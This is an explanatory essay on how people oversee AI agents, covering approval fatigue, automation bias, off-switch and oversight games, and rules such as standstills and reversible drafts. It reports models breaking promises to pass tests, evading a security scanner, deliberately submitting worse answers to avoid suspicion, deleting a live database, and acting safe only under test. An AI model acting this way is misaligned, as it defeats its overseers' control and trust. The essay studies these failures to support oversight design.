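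Users rejected 39% of plans, which shows that people often change an agent's course when they see all of it before the work starts. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake, since they may prefer another approach. People who ask for a plan have also already decided to spend time on it.

Many users have also switched off part of the review. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval prompts off.

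### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding project set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of the classifier that checks commands in auto mode.

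| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught very few commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone.

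The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose company's database is at risk. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Planted commands may be easier for the classifier to recognise than real ones. In the company's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the classifier missed 17%, compared with 11% in this test.

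Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

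These objections can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%. But the experiment measured only whether someone stopped a bad action. Suppose the booking agent asks permission to cancel the old contract, and the manager has heard only of supplier C. Approving leaves the manager with C, worth 30, while refusing keeps the old system, worth 50. The trial of supplier B is worth 85, so refusing saves 20 of the 55 points that approving would lose. The manager still loses the other 35 because they don't know about the trial. If managers caught the cancellation only 13.6% of the time, as the testers did with the dangerous command, asking permission would save them 2.7 points on average.

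### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention when someone has to approve many requests. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even if each tester became less careful, tiredness may not be the reason. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A break would help a tired reviewer, but it wouldn't change that expectation.

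Skimming can even be sensible. If checking a command properly takes 30 seconds, checking 1,000 takes more than eight hours. That isn't worth it if only one command is dangerous and the damage would take two hours to repair. It probably is worth it if that command would destroy the only copy of a customer database. But both commands arrive in the same kind of prompt, which makes it hard for the reviewer to know when to skim.

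### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing it. Thirty-six people who knew Python each worked on six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail. In the other two it had a *silent defect*, one that the checks didn't detect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

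Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but often not in a way that could expose the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code for a billing system ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't recognise what it meant.

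Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. They had no comparison group that reviewed code from a person. Some misses may therefore come from the difficulty of finding bugs rather than from trust in a machine.

Participants seemed to fix more silent defects when they had just seen the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had done one task with correct code in between. This fits the idea that people relax once things go well again, though the second group had only six people and the tasks were not the same.

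A description of the agent's steps can reassure people when it shouldn't. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge answers that a web-browsing agent had already produced. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw the process as a flowchart, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks also differed between the displays.

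The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster than with the original display, but about as accurately. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Anchoring and unseen alternatives

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes *anchoring*, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. There was a related effect in the Agentic Path Maps experiment, where people who saw only one extreme analysis moved further towards it.

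In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as settings that share the user's data by default. Participants did some tasks themselves. For others, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent. They could pause the recording, or skip it to show disagreement.

People avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. With bad default settings, for example, the share who avoided the manipulation rose from 33% to 80%. They avoided two kinds less often when supervising, and always avoided the other four. Participants tended to stop the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, so they could avoid a trap without noticing it.

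They paid less attention to what the agent hadn't chosen. Several looked only at the product it had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then went back to the website, noticed that the bags might be smaller and said they wouldn't have picked them. The other products had been on the website all along, so reviewers may miss an alternative even when the agent hasn't hidden it.

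The groups were small, and watching a recording is different from supervising a live agent. A direct test of anchoring would have half the participants choose a product before seeing the agent's choice, then compare how often each half agreed with it.

### Losing track of the work

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what may come next. People who supervise a machine can lose it because they no longer do the work themselves. None of these studies measured it directly, but participants described what losing it is like. In Tang and colleagues' study, eight participants said they had to switch between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

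In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people asked an agent whether annual passes to an aquarium in Seattle would cost their family less than daily tickets. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Even an attentive reviewer can miss an error. One task at the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied was to label when a fly's leg was moving in a video. A researcher there checks the labels with a simple graph, which should show a walking fly's left and right legs alternating. Some software numbers the first frame of a video 0 and other software numbers it 1, so if an agent moves data between the two without adjusting, every label is off by one frame. The program still runs and the legs still alternate on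 the graph, so a conscientious reviewer could easily approve the labels.

### Whether using agents weakens the skills of oversight

Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases where the machine fails. Someone who leaves all their programming to an agent loses practice at judging code, and a beginner may never learn to judge it.

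They add that training could make this worse. Companies may treat a user's approval as a sign of good work by the agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents could learn to write confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would make careful review even harder.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links AI use to weaker critical thinking, including a study that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay isn't the same as reviewing an agent's actions, and brain connectivity doesn't measure whether someone would catch a bad command. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't report a case of it.

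They also answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people documents to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so losing skill would probably make reviewers worse. People with more experience of AI agents did neither better nor worse than the rest. Experience alone doesn't seem to teach people to review well, but there was no sign that it had harmed them. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better. Some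 of this improvement may just be practice with the tasks, but it suggests that reviewers can improve when they find out what they missed, which people who approve an agent's requests at work often don't.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they point out that an explanation can itself anchor the reader and that no interface can give reviewers expertise they lack. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, an interface made participants faster and more confident but not more accurate.

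The third objection is that people won't need to oversee agents once agents reliably pursue their users' goals. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen, and that failures are unavoidable in systems that serve people with conflicting needs. Even an agent with the right goals may lack information that its overseer has.

To settle whether skills decline, researchers would have to follow reviewers for months, with some using agents and others not, and give both groups the same work to review at the end.

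### Comparing ways to oversee an agent

Oversight can also fail because of how a product divides the work between the person and the agent. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants, who used agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how much they delegated to the agent and how closely they involved the user.

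The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often users faced a problematic action than whether they could correct one once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users' success at stopping the remaining ones did not improve as much.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent attempts 30 problematic actions when the user supervises it step by step, and 15 when the user has agreed to a plan first. If users stop a third of them either way, 20 take effect in the first case and 10 in the second. The plan halves the number of problematic actions that take effect, even though users are no more vigilant.

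No strategy was best on all of the users' own ratings. Interviews suggested that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. This may be why people fail to stop a dangerous command that looks like the previous 50. But Chen and colleagues counted problematic actions, so their results don't show whether planning helps people discover alternatives. For example, a plan for moving to supplier C could contain no problematic action and still leave out the trial.

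### Which removed options a reviewer could detect

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the usual oversight tools, including plan previews, confirmation of individual steps, a way to pause or take over, and explanations of the agent's actions. All of these concern the course the agent has chosen. The table applies this point to the four ways an agent can narrow a manager's choices. Its entries are judgements based on the studies above, since none of them tested all four.

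| What the agent does | What the manager usually sees | What the manager could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Acts before review | The change itself, or an entry in a record | The change, if they look. They may not learn whether it is reversible |
| Makes a pre-commitment | An order, a message or a contract | The commitment. They learn the cost of leaving only if they read the terms |
| Bundles decisions | A plan or request with several parts | The parts, if the request lists them. They need some knowledge to tell which parts are separable |
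| Omits an alternative | The options that the agent included | Usually nothing, unless they know of another option or ask for one |

If the agent asks before it acts, an attentive manager has a good chance of protecting the fallback, because the prompt describes the action that would destroy it. Bundles and commitments are harder to catch, because the manager has to work out which options approval would rule out. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study also found approval prompts limiting, because they wanted to be able to suggest an alternative as well as accept or refuse.

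A fuller record would help with some omissions. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected real programming sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. In one session, the agent's final clean-up put saved data that the user wanted to keep at risk of deletion. The evidence was in the record before the user objected, but such evidence is often scattered across messages and tool output. Eight AI models that searched the records for decisions like this found only some of them.

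Even a complete record contains nothing about a supplier that the agent never found.

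## Why an agent would act instead of asking

An agent that asks for approval has to wait and may be refused. It can still do better by asking, because the reviewer may know that the action is a mistake. Researchers have studied this choice as a game between an agent and a person who can stop it. In the simplest version, asking is in the agent's interest as long as the person decides well.

### The off-switch game

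*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering a single action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person who oversees it, or switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows *U*. The robot doesn't, but it tries to get the best result for the person.

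Let *p(U)* be the chance that the person approves an action worth *U*, and let *E* stand for the average over everything the robot thinks *U* might be. The gain from waiting is:

E[p(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is what the robot can expect if it waits. The second is what it can expect from the better of acting and switching off if it has to choose without help.

A rational reviewer approves an action if its outcome would be good and refuses it otherwise. Waiting for such a reviewer therefore keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0, the value of switching off. Acting without review would keep the bad outcomes too, and switching off would give up the good ones, so waiting is never worse than either. It is better than both whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem in decision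 theory that information never has negative value to a rational decision-maker.

The result depends on the reviewer's answer being informative. If the off switch were triggered at random, the robot would do at least as well by deciding for itself. A robot that is certain of *U* also has nothing to learn from the answer, so it does worse by waiting if the reviewer might be wrong.

Suppose an agent is considering a change to a firm's booking system. The change has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20.

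| What the agent does | Expected value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Drops the change | 0 |
| Makes the change without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Asks a perfect reviewer | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Asks a reviewer who approves 97% of good changes and 86.4% of bad ones | 0.97 × 7 − 0.864 × 6 ≈ 1.61 |

The approval rates in the last row are only illustrative. The first is Claude Code users' approval rate for all permission prompts, good and bad together, and the second comes from Anthropic's test with a planted command. Nobody has measured both rates in the same people.

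At these rates, asking is worth only 0.61 more than acting. The reviewer saves 0.82 on average by stopping bad changes and loses 0.21 by stopping good ones. If the delay and interruption lose the firm more than 0.61, the agent serves it better by going ahead. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, and at that rate the gain from asking falls to 0.09. If the reviewer stopped half of the bad changes, the gain would rise to 2.79. So even an agent with no aims of its own has less reason to ask when the reviewer is inattentive.

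*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the version of the formula used here, with separate error rates for good and bad actions. The original off-switch paper assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. That assumption doesn't fit a reviewer who approves a dangerous command because the last fifty were harmless.

Designers can make an agent more willing to wait by making it less sure of what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more doubt than its evidence justifies becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also don't think an agent should always defer. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't give the child an off switch.

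### When asking is costly or means little

The off-switch game covers one decision, and the person always looks when the robot asks. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends it to a series of decisions and a person with limited attention. At each step, the agent chooses to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses to trust it or oversee. The person can change or stop an action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Overman and Bayati gave the person no way to override an agent that acts without asking because they wanted to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily.

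One paper proves that if an agent does better at some step by acting instead of asking, the person overseeing it is no worse off, provided two conditions hold. The agent and the person must have closely linked incentives, and the person must get no separate benefit from being asked. A designer can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the person the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. The guarantee is then true almost by definition, because anything that benefits the agent also benefits the person.

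An agent scored on speed doesn't meet these conditions. Overman and Bayati give a weaker guarantee for rewards that differ a little. If each side's reward differs from a shared reward by at most *κ* at each step, and *γ* is the discount on future rewards, the person loses at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*). With *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, the loss could reach 40, close to the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in their gridworld experiment, so the guarantee is weak even when the difference is small. Still, when they gave the two sides unequal costs in the gridworld, both learned to avoid every violation.

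They also tested the idea on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as email and payment services. Many of the instructions left out something important, such as one that asked the agent to make a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to trade or how much. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. However, another language model played the human, and it was trained on the same reward as the agent. The experiment is evidence that two cooperating models can learn when to ask, but a manager with other work to do might not respond as reliably.

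*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides. The agent knows more about what its proposal would do, and the person knows how much they care about each outcome.

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors detect a partly collapsed bracket, so the grab would probably bring down the stack and is worth −840 on average to the operator. The operator can't read the sensors. They think there is a 30% chance of a hazard like this, and they value a grab from a sound shelf at 430. They therefore expect the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and would approve it if asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100, so the robot grabs the item without asking and the stack falls.

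The robot here has the same aims as the operator. The harm happens because the operator doesn't take a question as a sign of danger. If both knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop the grab whenever the robot asked. Tong calculates that the two would gain 96 on average from this arrangement, after the cost of asking. The robot could also ask once, knowing that the operator will ignore the question, so that the operator takes the next one seriously.

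Tong therefore suggests designing systems so that an agent's questions are credible, or rare enough to be informative. People learn little from the questions of an agent that asks about every harmless command, which may be partly why they approve so many prompts.

### Proposals the agent chooses

In these games, the agent doesn't choose which alternatives the person sees. The off-switch game has one action and a fallback worth 0. In the two later games, a fixed policy supplies the proposals, and the agent decides only whether to ask about them.

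An agent that handles the booking decision has more freedom. It can ask before every step, as it should in the off-switch game, and still leave supplier B out of its proposals. A rational manager then approves supplier A and loses 25 points.

The agent may also be able to change the fallback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can set the value of switching off at 0 because nothing the robot does affects it. But if the booking agent cancels the old contract before it asks, even a rational manager who knows of no other supplier will approve supplier C. Asking is therefore poor evidence that an agent leaves the choice to its overseer.

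Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave for future work games in which the robot has more options or the person is unsure of its plans. They also note that a robot with another source of information about *U* might disable its off switch, investigate, and then decide whether to act.

### An argument that agents will limit reviewers on purpose

The off-switch game assumes that the agent wants what is best for its overseer. Without that assumption, there is an argument that capable agents will deliberately narrow their reviewers' choices:

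1. A refusal can lower the agent's score.
2. The agent can foresee the refusal.
3. The agent can change the menu before the review, or avoid the review altogether.
4. Training favours agents that do so.

Suppose an agent scores 1 if the firm gets a new booking system and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent thinks there is a 40% chance the manager would refuse, its expected score is 0.6 if it asks and 1 if it acts without asking, as long as nobody reverses or penalises what it does. The system's value to the manager isn't part of the calculation. The argument needs all four premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

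### Whether a refusal lowers the score

Whether being refused permission lowers an agent's score depends on how developers grade it. Developers often train programming agents by rewarding code that passes tests, and an agent that stops for lack of permission fails them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task with this conflict. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish. In one run, a version of OpenAI's o3 model made the promise and broke it, reasoning that if it kept the promise, the tests would fail and the grader would mark it down.

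But agents also overstep when a refusal would barely set them back. Every AuthorizationBench task had a permitted way to finish, yet agents overstepped in about a fifth of runs. Developers can also penalise an unsafe action far more than a question, as Overman and Bayati do in their shared reward. The premise is therefore true of only some training.

### Whether the agent can foresee a refusal

Models can already anticipate some kinds of check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff used internally for long tasks. The model took a series of steps to get around a scanner and stated this purpose in its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI concludes that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them. The company paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

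Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned about their grader in 30–32% of runs on tests designed to bring out this behaviour. They also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

A manager choosing between suppliers is harder to predict than a scanner or a set of tests, and none of these cases required a model to predict a particular person's decision. It is reasonable to expect that an agent that has read the manager's past messages might predict the choice well, but these cases don't show that.

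### Whether the agent can change the menu

The premise that an agent would act instead of asking has the most support. Agents have deleted databases, spent money and given up other people's places on waiting lists without asking. To do this, an agent needs only an account with enough permissions, not unusual ability.

OpenAI's scanner case also shows a less direct method, in which each of the model's steps could look acceptable on its own but the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The same problem arose when the manager moved customers to supplier C one group at a time.

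An agent can limit a reviewer's choices on purpose only if it knows which option the reviewer would prefer and removes that one. The fact that an agent deleted a database is not evidence that it can do this.

### Whether training favours limiting the reviewer

The best evidence on this point concerns *reward-seeking*, which Højmark and colleagues define as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output.

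A model that serves its users and one that pleases its grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, while in the other set these preferences were reversed. If the two copies then wrote different code, the researchers could see whose preference the model followed.

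They applied this to four versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, all before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often. When two other parties disagreed, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training.

The researchers then gave an early and a late version conflicting documents about honesty, and tested them on the task with the promise.

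| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after learning from them that the grader rewards finishing. Learning that the grader rewards honesty, however, nearly stopped the behaviour. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

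OpenAI never released these versions, and safety training might have changed the result. The upward trend was also weaker on two of the four main coding tests. To check their method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party correctly, but on three of four tests it rated a model trained to please users as slightly more inclined towards the grader.

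Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. This was a course project, and Olmo's training differs from o3's, so the result doesn't refute the original finding. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, which might explain the difference.

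Even an agent that strongly seeks reward wouldn't necessarily limit its reviewer's choices. If its grader checks only whether the task is finished, the agent has a reason to skip approval. If the grader counts the manager's approval, the agent has a reason to ask, but also to leave out the better suppliers so that approval is more likely. If the grader checks whether the agent offered every supplier, the agent will probably offer them all, at least while it believes that someone is checking.

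How far ahead an agent's aims reach also matters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode. Such an agent might hide supplier B today, but would have little reason to restrict what the manager can choose next year. The essay argues that several related motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

Other research supports the broader claim that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports four controlled tests in which language models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only when a situation resembled a test. In some cases the models' ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer who measured only performance would have missed it.

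Developers can try to train the opposite behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of realistic situations to reward traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. They studied whether the benefits extend beyond the situations used in training.

None of this research tested whether training makes agents narrow a reviewer's options. It supports the weaker claim that some training makes some models follow the grader over the people they work for when the two conflict.

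### Vague instructions, forgotten limits and eagerness to finish

An agent can also act too early without considering its reviewer. If the manager says "sort out the booking system", it may treat signing a contract as part of the job. Qu and colleagues' comparison of requests with and without stated permissions suggests that clearer instructions would prevent some of these cases.

The agent may also lose track of a limit. A language model can work with only so much text at once, so on a long task its software may shorten the earlier conversation and drop an instruction the user gave at the start. Reminders helped in Liu and colleagues' tests, which is consistent with forgetting, though a reminder might also make the plan seem more important.

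Or the agent may be too persistent. OpenAI warns that a model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions when it keeps working on a hard problem. Suppose the chance of overstepping is 1% at each step, regardless of what happened before. The chance of overstepping at least once is then about 10% over 10 steps and about 87% over 200.

Training can make agents more likely to act without asking, even if developers never reward that habit directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the mechanism in a small simulated model. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to occur in high-quality actions still became more common.

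Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task and asks for permission in half of them. It succeeds in 30 of the 50 attempts where it asks and 40 of the 50 where it doesn't, perhaps because it asks less when it already has a good plan. If training reinforces every success equally, 40 of the 70 reinforced attempts, or 57%, are ones where the agent didn't ask. The agent learns to ask less, even though asking didn't cause any of the failures.

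Training could favour early action without producing an agent that plans around its reviewer, which weakens the argument for deliberate limits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that most current work on the subject relies on qualitative arguments. Researchers could use this method to find out why agents stop asking.

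OpenAI's scanner case is harder to explain as carelessness. The model stated that it was avoiding the scanner, so it had not forgotten the check or misunderstood the request. It may still have been eager to finish and treated the scanner as one more obstacle. It also told the user what it was doing, which an agent trying to hide its actions from its overseer would be unlikely to do.

### How to tell carelessness from strategy

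Each explanation predicts a different response when researchers change one feature of a task and leave the rest alone.

| Change to the task | Expected result |
|---|---|
| State exactly which actions need approval | Less early action, if vague instructions are the cause |
| Repeat the limit just before the relevant step | Less early action, if the agent had forgotten it |
| Give full credit for stopping to wait for an answer | Less early action, if the agent is eager to finish |
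| Lead the agent to expect a refusal instead of an approval | More early action, if the agent is avoiding the reviewer |

The last change, to the reviewer's likely answer, is the most informative because carelessness doesn't depend on that answer. Agents that respond to it might still mean well when they act early. In the off-switch game, an agent that cares only about its overseer's interests will act without asking if it expects the reviewer to refuse a good action by mistake.

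Researchers could also vary why an agent expects the manager to refuse. They could tell some agents that the manager knows something about supplier A that the agent doesn't, and tell others that the manager refuses most requests without reading them. An agent that serves the manager should ask more often in the first case, because the answer could reveal a mistake. An agent that protects its own score should avoid asking in both cases.

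Just telling the agent what to expect may not work. When Højmark and colleagues put conflicting preferences in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated them as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Partly for this reason, they taught models about the grader through extra training. Researchers could teach beliefs about a reviewer in the same way.

Reading the agent's reasoning would help but isn't enough, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, as Højmark and colleagues point out. They cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training runs, including where the model had written nothing about grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, adds that a model can cheat out of narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests,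 without thinking about its reward.

If agents acted early in 20% of runs when they expected approval and in 30% when they expected refusal, the experiment would need about 300 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The same design would work for testing omission. An agent could learn in some runs that the manager likes trials and in others that the manager dislikes them, while a quick move to supplier C always earns it a higher score. An agent that selects options for the manager's benefit should mention the trial more often when the manager likes trials. If the agent mentions it less often in those runs, the agent is probably leaving the trial out because the manager would choose it.

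## Rules that keep alternatives open

A firm can stop an agent from acting early without knowing why it does so. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is too eager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has planted instructions in what it reads, or it has a goal of its own. Blocking the action works in all four cases. Regulators have long used similar rules on companies and government agencies. But a rule that blocks one action may not prevent another. For instance, a ban on cancelling contracts won't help a manager who receives a report that leaves out supplier B.

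### Waiting until the review ends

The usual way to prevent early action is a *standstill rule*, which forbids anyone to carry out a decision while it is under review. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the EU's rule for mergers. Companies above certain sizes must notify the European Commission before they merge and then wait for clearance. If they don't, the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

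The rule covers steps that contribute to a lasting change in who controls a company, so companies can still prepare for a deal. The rule also makes it harder to split a deal into innocent-looking parts. According to Chambers, if several steps depend on each other, the companies need clearance before the first one. When the Commission works out whether deals are large enough to review, it also adds together those that the same two parties make within two years.

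Authorities enforce these rules. Mondaq's *The toll of non-compliance* counted 39 decisions and $62.7 million in fines for breaches of merger procedure in 2025 across the jurisdictions it surveyed. These figures don't show how many companies waited because of the rules, and some may still risk merging early. In July 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the furniture retailers XXXLutz and Porta had started to merge too soon. As the GRAIL case showed, a fine deters a company only if it outweighs the gain from closing early. An AI agent doesn't pay fines, so a firm has to enforce a standstill by withholding the access the agent would need to break it.

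The Council on Environmental Quality's nonbinding *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* has a similar rule for US environmental review. Until the review ends, an agency should take no action on a proposal if the action would harm the environment or "limit the choice of reasonable alternatives". This limit used to be in regulations that the council, a White House office, set for the whole government. The council withdrew them in 2025 and made the withdrawal final in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Agencies now write their own procedures.

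The Department of the Interior has kept this limit too, but in a handbook instead of a regulation. In its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the department explains that internal procedures let it change policy more quickly. The limit is therefore also easier to change. Congress may alter the system again. The Senate passed a bill to speed up permits in November 2026, as Geman (2026) reported in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, but its passage through the House was still uncertain a week later.

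Waiting has drawbacks, so both kinds of rule have exceptions or limits. Under the template, applicants can keep working on plans and designs, and an agency considering whether to fund a project can let them buy land, order equipment that takes a long time to arrive, or pay for an option to purchase. An option leaves the decision open, but the agency might feel pressure to approve a project once the applicant has bought equipment for it. Interior Department officials can also skip the review to deal with an imminent threat to life or property.

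Most federal actions never get a full review. The Department of the Interior (2026) published 541 final environmental impact statements between 2010 and 2024, or about 36 a year. Across the government, agencies exempt actions about 100,000 times a year using *categorical exclusions*, which cover types of action that normally do little harm. A firm could divide its AI agents' work similarly, with a standstill for a few decisions and none for routine ones.

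### Drafts, backups and holding periods

An agent can often do most of a job without changing anything that matters. It can write an email and leave it for the manager to send, or set up a new booking system on a test site. If the manager reviews the finished work and rejects it, things stay as they were.

UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* sort actions by their consequences and how easy they are to reverse. The table applies these categories to the booking project.

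| Type of action | Booking example | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Only reads information | Compare suppliers' prices | Automatic, with limited access |
| Local and reversible | Edit a draft report | Automatic, with a record of changes |
| Shared and reversible | Put the new system on a test site | Notify the people affected |
| External and consequential | Email every customer | A person approves the exact action |
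| Irreversible or destructive | Delete the customer records | Two people approve, or someone uses an emergency procedure |

The slides also explain how Replit's agent was able to delete Jason Lemkin's database. His freeze on changes was only an instruction, and the agent's credentials worked on both the development database and the live one. Separate credentials would have stopped the deletion even if the agent ignored the freeze.

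Backups make some destructive actions reversible, but only if they survive the action and someone knows how to restore them. Lemkin's data survived, but PocketOS lost the backups that shared a storage volume with its database. A firm should keep a copy that the agent can't reach and practise restoring it. Backups can't recall an email or cancel a contract, though. Test sites and extra copies also cost money, and a change that waits too long on a test site may no longer fit the live system.

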